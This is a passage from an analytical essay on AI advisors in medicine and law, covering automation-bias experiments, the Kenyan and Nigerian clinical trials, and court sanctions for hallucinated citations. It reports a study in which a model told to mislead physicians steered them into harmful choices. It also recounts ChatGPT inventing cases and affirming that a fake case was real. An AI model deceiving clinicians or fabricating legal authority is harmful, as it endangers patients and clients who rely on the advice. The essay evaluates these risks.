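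Those 20 errors may also be worse than the ones the advisor prevents. If each new error did three times as much harm as each prevented one, the loss from wrong advice would be equivalent to 60 points instead of 20, while the gain from right advice would still be 15. The advice would then have to be right more than 80% of the time (60/75) to do more good than harm.

The formula assumes that doctors working alone would do equally well on the cases where the advice is right and the cases where it is wrong. Researchers can arrange this by choosing where to put the errors, but real mistakes tend to fall on hard cases. In Chanda's study, physicians working alone were right 73% of the time on the cases CORA got right and 52% of the time on the cases it got wrong. After they saw its answers, the first figure rose to 90% and the second fell to 34%.

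With the physicians' overall unaided accuracy of 71%, the formula gives a threshold of 66%. With the two separate baselines, right advice raised accuracy by 16 points and wrong advice lowered it by 18, so the threshold falls to about 53%. CORA was right 87.5% of the time, well above both thresholds. Planted errors may make bad advice look more harmful than it usually is, because an error does more harm on a case the doctor would have got right.

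### Experience, later evidence and human advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested whether more experienced doctors are harder to mislead. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience helped a lot, but even they rated most mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

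These drops are larger than the one in the Pakistani trial. One reason may be that the first ten suggestions were correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that early experience with a system strongly affects how people use it later. A doctor whose new advisor performs well for the first few weeks could also become less watchful. But the radiologists were rating images, and a written case may give a doctor more to check the advice against.

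*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 225 physicians. They made harmful choices at 49% of the targeted decision points when the model was told to mislead them, compared with 2% when it was told to help. Experience gave no clear protection against the deception.

Doctors in a clinic who miss an AI's mistake at first may still miss it after seeing how the patient responds. In a study published in *PLOS Digital Health* in July 2026 and described in DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), doctors judged a treatment for an invented disease after an AI had wrongly sorted the patients into high and low sensitivity to it. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, but the doctors rated it highly effective in the supposedly sensitive patients and moderately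 effective in the others. In a second experiment, patients recovered at the same rate whether or not they received the treatment, and the doctors made the same mistake. They did no better than lay people had in an earlier study.

The lead author, the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, attributes this partly to causal illusion, the belief that two events are connected when they aren't. If many patients recover anyway, a useless drug will seem to work. Real doctors know more about their patients and their drugs than these participants could. The researchers accept that the effect may be weaker in specialties where doctors constantly adjust treatment.

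Doctors may be no more careful with a person's advice than with an AI's, although the term "automation bias" suggests otherwise. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was an AI or a human specialist. Qazi's trial had no group that received the same errors from a supposed colleague, so some of the drop may reflect how doctors treat any confident second opinion, though the harm to patients would be the same.

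Doctors can also trust an advisor too little. Medical Economics describes algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a machine's advice even after learning that the machine is more accurate. According to the article, this aversion appears in roughly 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. The physicians in Chanda's study lost more right answers by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. A remedy that only makes doctors more suspicious could therefore do more harm than good.

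### Accuracy figures and traffic lights

Showing the reasons for a recommendation has a poor record as a safeguard against wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Jabbour and others, in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. Explanations can even increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

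A model's stated confidence isn't a dependable warning of error either. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three chatbots 60 cases on Indian contract law, where the rules had changed. Meta AI was confidently wrong in 31.7% of them, often because it applied the old rules. Its average stated confidence was 9.1 out of 10. Perplexity was confidently wrong in 15.0% of the cases and ChatGPT in 6.7%.

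In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tried combining the confidence of several models. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a traffic light.

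Lahore University of Management Sciences set out the rules for the lights when it registered the trial. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged their ratings. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. Only two of the three raters were independent of the advisor, because GPT-5.1 was rating advice presented as its own.

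The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on those, or roughly two-thirds of the 23-point drop in the 2025 trial, though the two trials used different models for the advice. The true benefit could also be too small to matter, since the interval goes as low as 1.4 points.

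The accuracy figure and the traffic light were shown together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The accuracy figure was misleading for this set of cases, because ChatGPT-5.1 presumably does far better than 50% on standard tests, while only half of the recommendations the physicians saw were sound. The data alone favour neither explanation, but a figure that overstated the advice's reliability is unlikely to have made anyone more sceptical of it, so the lights probably accounted for most of the benefit.

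A wrong red light may lead a doctor to discard good advice, and a wrongly reassuring light may stop the doctor from checking bad advice. The rule for green is strict, so false reassurance would more often come from orange, which covers everything between ChatGPT's usual accuracy and complete certainty. The registration includes a plan to compare the effects of the different colours. That comparison matters more than the average gain. The nearest evidence on a misleading cue is Chanda's finding that physicians kept their own right answer far less often when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one.

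Red lights would also be less trustworthy in a clinic than in the trial. If the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, 89% of red lights are correct when half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, but only 47% are correct when one recommendation in ten is wrong. Doctors who find that most alarms are false may start to ignore them. Automatic citation checkers already have this problem in law. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of research on legal AI, describes a test on briefs with planted errors in which the checker that found the most errors (83%) flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

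Planted errors are probably also easier for the raters to detect than a model's own mistakes. The researchers added the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes that it might never have made itself. A model may well rate its own wrong answers highly, and other models trained on similar text may do the same. A better test would use wrong answers that the advisor had produced on its own.

Chanda and colleagues propose other designs that they haven't tested. An advisor could show the doctor when its search found little, show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject, or require an explicit check before the doctor changes an answer. The explicit check resembles a suggestion in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to counter mental shortcuts by making users think slowly and deliberately. It would also take up time that doctors hope to save by using an advisor.

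### The missing experiment in law

Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment that gives lawyers or judges written legal advice with planted errors. *From Process to Evidence* surveys studies of hallucinations in general-purpose models, errors in commercial research tools, preferences between AI and human answers in teaching, and citation checking by software, but none of these studies shows how often a lawyer notices a mistake.

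Researchers could run the experiment fairly easily by giving lawyers research memos in which some links lead to a real decision that doesn't support the text, such as the Missouri case that Lexis+ AI cited for a law the court had struck down. They could then count how many lawyers repeated the mistake in their advice to the client. Scoring might be simpler than in medicine, because the court record usually shows whether a cited decision supports the point.

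The closest research on judges concerns risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this work in *Man and Machine*. In the first randomized field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges followed the score's recommendation 70% of the time, but error rates didn't differ significantly between decisions made with the score and those made without it. Some of that 70% must be cases where the judge would have decided the same way anyway. Another study found that the recommendations influenced judges less over time.

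Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance in this evidence. That is mildly reassuring, but a risk score is a number based on a few facts about a defendant, and judges have long made the same prediction themselves. They might find it much harder to resist a fluent memo with citations on an unfamiliar point of law.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a larger, more recent experiment with an LLM assistant called JudgeGPT. It randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive JudgeGPT with training in how to use it, JudgeGPT with general training on technology and law, or only the general training. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT were more likely to adopt it. This design can measure the effects of access and training, but not how judges respond to a particular wrong answer.

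### Loss of skill

In the break-even formula, *H*, the doctor's accuracy without AI, is fixed. If relying on AI gradually makes doctors worse at working without it, they will also get worse at catching its mistakes, so *B* may fall along with *H*.

Medical Economics mentions a loss of proficiency among doctors exposed to AI. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the live video. In a 2025 study at four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients in the two periods may explain part of the fall. It also concerns detection in images, which depends on constant visual attention. It is unknown whether doctors who ask an advisor about drug doses or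 diagnoses lose their judgment in the same way.

In law, the Minnesota experiment found no loss of understanding over about three hours. One of the researchers conceded in a reply on Leiter Reports (2026) that the experiment's highly structured tasks were "quite artificial", and that this may be one reason the students who had used AI reasoned better afterwards. A junior lawyer who gets only a topic and a deadline might use AI to skip the reading.

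## Trials in working clinics

Trials with written cases can't show whether patients get better. The best evidence on that comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. They treat everything from infants' fevers to high blood pressure, often with no senior colleague to ask.

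### How AI Consult works

Penda's advisor, AI Consult, runs in the background during each visit. Whenever an officer finishes one part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis, and moves to another, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The prompt contains a summary of Kenyan guidelines, details of what Penda's clinics can offer, and sample responses. The model checks the notes against the guidelines in the prompt and, unlike OpenEvidence, does not search a library.

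The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer doesn't have to change anything.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. An advisor like OpenEvidence would probably not have helped, because Njeri had no reason to ask it about the boy's heart.

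Penda's first version, introduced in 2024, gave feedback only when the officer clicked a button to ask for it. Officers used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when this version was in use. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters. The physicians who reviewed the records found that the tool's guidance followed local guidelines 99% of the time, but that it made actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%).

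Of those harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes. That is 58% if each of the 115 encounters had one harmful recommendation, even though officers changed their notes in only 38% of all encounters. Penda's own staff had earlier found no unsafe advice in 99 cases. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding none would be less than one in a thousand, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards.

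### The 2025 quality-improvement study

In early 2025 Penda gave the background version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from 5,666 of these visits, chosen at random, without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval, 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than clinicians without it. The published figures imply that the panel found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with AI Consult and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

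OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, helped analyze it and chose the physicians on the panel. Most authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. The physicians didn't know the purpose of the study, which makes deliberate favouritism unlikely. They often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29), but random disagreement would be more likely to hide a real effect than create a false one.

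A bigger problem is that the panel saw only the notes, which the tool prompts clinicians to improve. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. History-taking errors fell the most, by 32%, but a reader of the notes can't tell whether a clinician failed to ask a question or just didn't write down the answer. When GPT-4.1 and o3 graded the notes, they found that treatment errors fell by 21.5% and 19.1%, which were larger reductions than the physicians found. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because an LLM had already checked the notes as clinicians wrote them.

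Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits, but about 60% didn't answer. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' later behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of their care, because only 8% of those who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12% of those who had received only appropriate ones.

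### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a more rigorous test. Between April and July 2025, the researchers randomly chose which of 103 clinical officers had AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research, and two authors held stock options in Penda.

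The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and physicians who didn't know each patient's group decided which events counted as failures.

Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). But in the trial's main analysis, which adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77).

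The reversal probably happened because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 23% of the patients in the tool group but only 9% of those in the comparison group. To take a hypothetical example, a tool might cut failures from 4% to 3% at a clinic with sicker patients and from 1% to 0.75% at another. If three-quarters of the tool group but only a quarter of the comparison group attend the first clinic, the overall failure rates are 2.4% with the tool and 1.75% without it, so the tool looks harmful even though it helped at both clinics. In the trial, the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each was very imprecise.

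The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.55 to 1.08, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, with a best estimate of five fewer. Agweyu and colleagues write in the abstract that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure", but that is too strong, because the results are compatible with both a useful reduction and none at all. They also describe any benefit as probably modest. That is fair in absolute terms, but only about 20 patients in 1,000 have a treatment failure, so preventing five failures would be a large relative improvement.

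The result is more reassuring about harm, since it makes a large increase in treatment failures unlikely. However, the trial was too small to show much about rare, severe harms. Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's six deaths and 27 hospitalizations to the tool, but if the advice killed one patient in 10,000, a group of 4,693 would most likely include no such death.

The notes did improve. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 encounters, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. Running the model cost about four cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

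### A second opinion in Nigeria

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of judging care from notes by having a physician see every patient too. They worked at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 21 community health extension workers, who also have a three-year diploma. A health worker examined the patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from an LLM and could then revise the plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the health worker's plans from before and after the feedback without being told which was which.

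The LLM's advice was never used to treat anyone, so the study measured the quality of decisions and not patients' health. In one example, a health worker planned to prescribe naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure, to a woman with a painful joint in her leg and a blood pressure of 163/107. The LLM advised rechecking her blood pressure and, if it was still high, treating it before starting the drug.

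Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients and their diagnoses for 41%. They reported that the LLM had helped them give better care in 95% of encounters. The physicians who had seen the patients mostly disagreed, finding errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The revised plans were 2.5 percentage points less likely to leave out a needed medicine, but included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

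Three academic physicians also reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients. They hadn't met the patients, but they had the on-site physicians' notes and all the test results. The researchers had chosen these 59 cases because the on-site physicians had rated the original plan as especially harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans.

| Who graded the plans | Patients | Original plans with an error | Change after LLM advice |
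|---|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians | 450 | 64% | −1 point |
| On-site physicians | 59 selected | 93% | −4 points |
| Academic physicians | The same 59 | 63% | −16 points |

Only the academics' result was statistically significant. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics gave the revised plans more credit for treating it than the on-site physicians did. The academics had more training and may have been right about the long-term risk. But the on-site physicians had talked to the patients, and may have doubted that someone who came in about a painful leg would keep taking blood pressure pills.

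As a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, the researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms. The LLM's advice led health workers to drop about 30 malaria tests, one of which would have been positive. In that case the LLM had advised making sure the test was positive before treating, but the health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the drug. The advice also led health workers to add 27 tests for anemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each was positive.

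The anemia results also show a weakness in using the on-site physicians as the standard, the same weakness that concordance has. Tests found anemia in 49 patients. Health workers had ordered a test for four of them before the advice and five after it, and the physicians had ordered one for only four. Plans closer to the physicians' would still have missed nearly all of these cases. The physicians were, however, much better than the health workers at avoiding unnecessary tests.

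The health workers did little better than chance at telling helpful advice from unhelpful advice. The LLM suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. GPT-5 classified 53% of these as bringing the plan closer to the physician's and 35% as moving it further away. Health workers followed about 37% of the helpful suggestions and 34% of the unhelpful ones. Giving the LLM the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's improved its advice on tests, but its advice overall improved only slightly, so incomplete notes explain only part of the problem.

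### Why better notes haven't led to measurably better outcomes

The simplest explanation for the Kenyan result is that treatment failure was too rare for the trial to detect a realistic improvement. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from a tool that had cut treatment errors by 13%. If failures also fell by 13%, they would go from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17. Detecting that reliably would take roughly 130,000 patients, allowing for the grouping of patients by officer. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, gave Michigan Public a similar figure of 139,000 for a trial that could detect a meaningful difference.

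*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that the outcomes easiest to attribute to an LLM tend to matter less to patients than outcomes such as death, which have many other causes.

Most of Penda's patients also have illnesses that clear up without much treatment, as Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The 2025 study supports him. Its panel found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the phone weren't feeling better after eight days. Most of those errors can't have made much difference within a week. Some could matter later. Untreated high blood pressure, for example, may take years to cause a stroke, so a 14-day trial would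 miss the benefit of treating it.

Ignored alerts probably contributed too. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts from the trial, the expert panel rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed this advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response justified in 28.4% of cases.

Coaching may lead clinicians to follow more of the advice. In the first month of the 2025 study, before Penda began coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4%, and the true effect could have been zero. Penda then showed clinicians how their rates of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the software recorded alerts without displaying them. The randomized trial added no incentives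 to use the tool. But following more of the advice only helps if the advice is good, and in Nigeria almost half of the suggestions wouldn't have brought the plan closer to the physician's.

The most worrying explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. Besides the overall ratings, the trial measured several specific decisions. It found no clear improvement in antibiotic use for fever, malaria prescribing, or the detection of high blood pressure and malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a real gain. But the comparison for high blood pressure had about 2,800 adults in each group, and officers newly diagnosed the condition in 4.7% of those seen with the tool and 5.5% of those seen without it.

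Both groups of officers also worked in the same clinics, so some of the benefit may have spread to officers without the tool. One clinician in the 2025 study thought better notes had had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Penda was also already auditing its officers' work, which left less room for improvement than at a typical clinic.

AI Consult probably improved some decisions, as it did for the boy with the heart defect, but too few to change a 14-day outcome measurably in a trial of this size. The Nigerian results are a reason to give the improvement in the notes less weight, but not to dismiss it, because that study tested a different system and AI Consult may have worked better after Penda's months of adjustment and coaching.

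### Studies since July 2026

In most newer studies, doctors gradually stopped using these tools. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (August 2026) tested an advisor called SHAKED in the emergency department of a specialist hospital. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that the four-week study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Experts considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

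Doctors had to open SHAKED themselves, and their use of it fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who used it for two patients in three at the start of a shift would use it for about one in eight after eight hours. Tired doctors may most need a second opinion, which is an argument for checks that run in the background, like Penda's.

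Clinicians may still ignore output that appears automatically. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) describes a randomized trial, involving 284 outpatient clinicians, of a tool that summarizes patients' charts. The tool, built into the Epic record system, produced 74,474 unrequested summaries, and clinicians interacted with only 14.2% of them. That rate halved between the first and third months. Clinicians might pay more attention to an advisor, because a summary is less urgent than a red alert and gives no clinical advice.

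Clinicians sometimes keep using an assistant. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes one at a European university hospital that answers clinicians' questions from patient records and medical literature. In five months, 1,028 people used it, and more than half of clinicians used it at least weekly, mostly to find or summarize information. The study did not measure patients' health.

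Nobody seems to have published a randomized trial from a richer country that shows whether patients do better when their doctors consult an advisor like OpenEvidence. The Kenyan result can't show this either. Doctors in richer countries have more training and better access to specialists, so they may have less to gain, but hospital patients are also sicker, so each error prevented could matter more.

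### No comparable trial in law

No one appears to have randomly assigned lawyers an AI advisor and then tracked their clients' outcomes. Part of the difficulty is that a win for one side in court is usually a loss for the other, whereas one patient's recovery doesn't make another patient ill. If both sides used the same advisor, every brief could improve without changing the overall share of cases that claimants win.

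It is also hard to tell whether a client did well. A $40,000 settlement is a good result in a weak case but a poor one in a strong case. Settlement terms are also often confidential. Sometimes the best legal advice is not to sue, which leaves no result to count.

These problems are smaller where many people have similar cases with clear outcomes. Harvard researchers have run randomized trials that offered a lawyer to some tenants facing eviction and to some people appealing decisions on unemployment benefits. A legal-aid office could run a similar trial by giving half of its lawyers an AI advisor and comparing how many of each group's clients kept their homes. Tenants in eviction cases lose their homes much more often than treatment failed among Penda's patients, so such a trial could be far smaller than the one Mateen describes.

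## Court records of AI errors in legal filings

Nobody has tracked clients' outcomes, but public court records include cases in which someone relied on an AI answer without checking it. Anyone can read most American court filings and look up the decisions they cite. Opposing lawyers have a strong motive to do so, since a brief that relies on invented law is easy to discredit. Judges and their clerks often read the cited decisions too.

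Some courts now make the side that filed the errors pay for this checking. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an order that made a plaintiff's lawyers cover the defendant's costs of identifying fabricated citations. In another case, *Support Community v. MPH International*, the plaintiff's attorney told the other side about defects in its brief, opposed its attempt to withdraw the brief, and won fees in October 2025.

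### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis at HEC Paris and Sciences Po, began collecting these decisions in April 2025 because he had noticed how little data there was. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The collection had 129 cases in its first months (The Decoder, 2025, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*) and 2,334 by late November 2026.

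Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark. Charlotin says he makes some exceptions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Most entries concern fake citations, but he also includes invented arguments.

Hicks reports that more than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers and that most of the others involve people representing themselves. According to Vaquill (2026), an AI vendor, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed as of 10 October, or about two-thirds, came from the United States. The American share is high partly because American court records are so accessible, so it doesn't show that American lawyers are more careless than others.

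### Is the number of cases falling?

Charlotin's counts for 2026 are 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. He also told Robert that the total seems fairly low, and he doesn't regard hallucinations as a serious problem for the courts. He offers his own citation checker, Pelaikan, with paid plans, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). If anything, that gives him a reason to exaggerate the problem, so his view deserves some extra weight.

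Others are more worried. Rodriguez (2026), a professor of legal writing at Brooklyn Law School, describes an "alarming rise" in lawyers' use of fictitious AI output in federal courts, though his article came out before the third-quarter figures. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to solve the problem. His list, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October 2026, and he writes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) that he was "proved wrong". He provisionally attributes 18% of the entries to lawyers and 64% to people without a lawyer.

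The recent counts are incomplete, because Charlotin often finds a decision well after the court issued it. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November, but it had only 117 decisions from the fourth quarter. If the November figures come from the same day, at least 33 of the additions were older decisions.

An earlier count suggests a longer delay. TinyApps reported 1,545 cases on 4 June. The November total, minus the 493 decisions from the third and fourth quarters, is 1,841. At the second quarter's average rate, about 124 of those probably date from the rest of June. So courts had issued roughly 1,720 of these decisions by 4 June, and the database was missing about one in ten of them at the time. If it is missing a similar number now, and half of those are from the third quarter, that quarter's count will eventually rise to about 460, level with the first. The drop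 from the first quarter to the second is small enough to be chance. The fourth-quarter figure is the least informative, because its decisions are the newest and the quarter isn't over.

Even a real fall could have other causes. Lawyers may be checking more carefully for fear of sanctions. Judges may be addressing fake citations with only a short remark, which would keep a case out of the database. The counts also combine lawyers with people representing themselves, so they don't show whether lawyers are improving.

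The second difficulty is that nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the counts can't give an error rate. The available figures probably support Charlotin's view, though. He recorded 1,273 decisions in the first three quarters of 2026. If two-thirds were American and a third of those involved lawyers, fewer than 300 concerned American lawyers, out of more than 1.3 million. Most lawyers now use AI, if the surveys are right, and use has been growing, so a steady number of cases would mean a falling rate per AI-assisted filing.

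That count includes only lawyers who were caught. There is no good estimate of what share of bad filings led to a decision that Charlotin found. If it were one in a hundred, a ratio chosen only for illustration, the true number would be closer to 30,000. A Pennsylvania case shows how unreliable detection can be. The judge had noticed false citations in a motion and was drafting an order about them, but waited to see whether the other side would use false citations too. The other side's response flagged just one nonexistent quotation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania.

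Much legal work never reaches a court. If an advisor misstates the law in a letter telling a client not to sue, no opponent will read the letter. Charlotin's database is good evidence that fake citations are a small share of what courts receive, but it provides very little information about the advice lawyers give in private.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

Court orders also explain how the checking failed. In the first well-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee. Avianca argued that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted decisions showing that a bankruptcy pauses this deadline. He practised in state courts, and his firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account. It used Fastcase, which gave it only limited access to federal cases.

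So Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he took for "a super search engine". Castel recounts in *Mata v. Avianca* that Schwartz first told it to argue that the deadline was paused and later asked it for more cases, but Schwartz never asked whether the argument was right.

Schwartz looked for one of the decisions, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it, but he still submitted it to the court. He testified that he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to access, because it hadn't occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz wasn't admitted to that court. LoDuca read it for style but didn't open any of the cases, relying on Schwartz, whom he had known for more than 25 years.

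Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. When Castel, the judge, ordered copies, Schwartz and LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and got the answer that it could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem early. He ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000, and made the two lawyers write to each judge named as an author of the fake opinions, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

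### *Lacey v. State Farm*

Two years later, the lawyers in *Lacey v. State Farm* had neither of the excuses available to Schwartz, that ChatGPT was new and that he had no better tool. Ellis George and K&L Gates, the two firms representing Jackie Lacey against her insurer, filed a ten-page brief on whether the insurer could keep certain documents confidential. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases didn't exist. The order and the lawyers' sworn statements are in the records of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025).

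Trent Copeland, the senior lawyer at Ellis George, was preparing for a trial due to start on the day the brief was filed. He used CoCounsel, Google's Gemini and Westlaw's AI tool to put together an outline, and emailed it to K&L Gates without mentioning AI. He couldn't say which tool had produced the errors, or whether he had introduced some himself while copying his notes. Gemini seems the most likely source of the invented cases, because the other two search a legal library, but the court record doesn't confirm this. The case shows that having professional research tools doesn't protect a lawyer who skips the checking, but it doesn't prove that one of those tools invented a decision.

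K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using legal AI tools until they had completed training. That rule didn't help, because the text arrived by email from a trusted colleague at another firm. One K&L Gates partner presumed someone would check the citations during final preparation of the brief. Copeland assumed someone had already checked them, although he had read the California bar's guidance on AI and knew he had to verify AI output.

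The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, to handle disputes over evidence. He found the brief's authorities persuasive, or at least intriguing, but when he looked them up, he couldn't verify two of them. He emailed the lawyers at about 4 p.m., and by 6 p.m. they had sent a new version that removed those two errors but contained about half a dozen others. An associate thanked him for catching citations that had been "inadvertently included". The remaining errors emerged only after Wilner ordered a review of every citation.

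Wilner's first check caught only two of roughly nine errors, although he was reading carefully and had Westlaw open. Lawyers and judges who read less carefully probably miss many more. The errors were hard to spot partly because the brief's account of the law was mostly about right, so a reader who knew the field had little reason to be suspicious. Wilner wrote that he nearly put the false material into a judicial order.

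He struck the briefs, refused Lacey's request for access to documents, and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. Lacey didn't have to pay any of it, but she lost the ruling because of her lawyers' mistake.

Adding lawyers to a case doesn't necessarily mean its filings are checked more carefully. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, five lawyers signed filings that contained fabricated and misrepresented legal authority. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five had broken the rule on what a signature certifies.

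### *Leiske v. Kidd*

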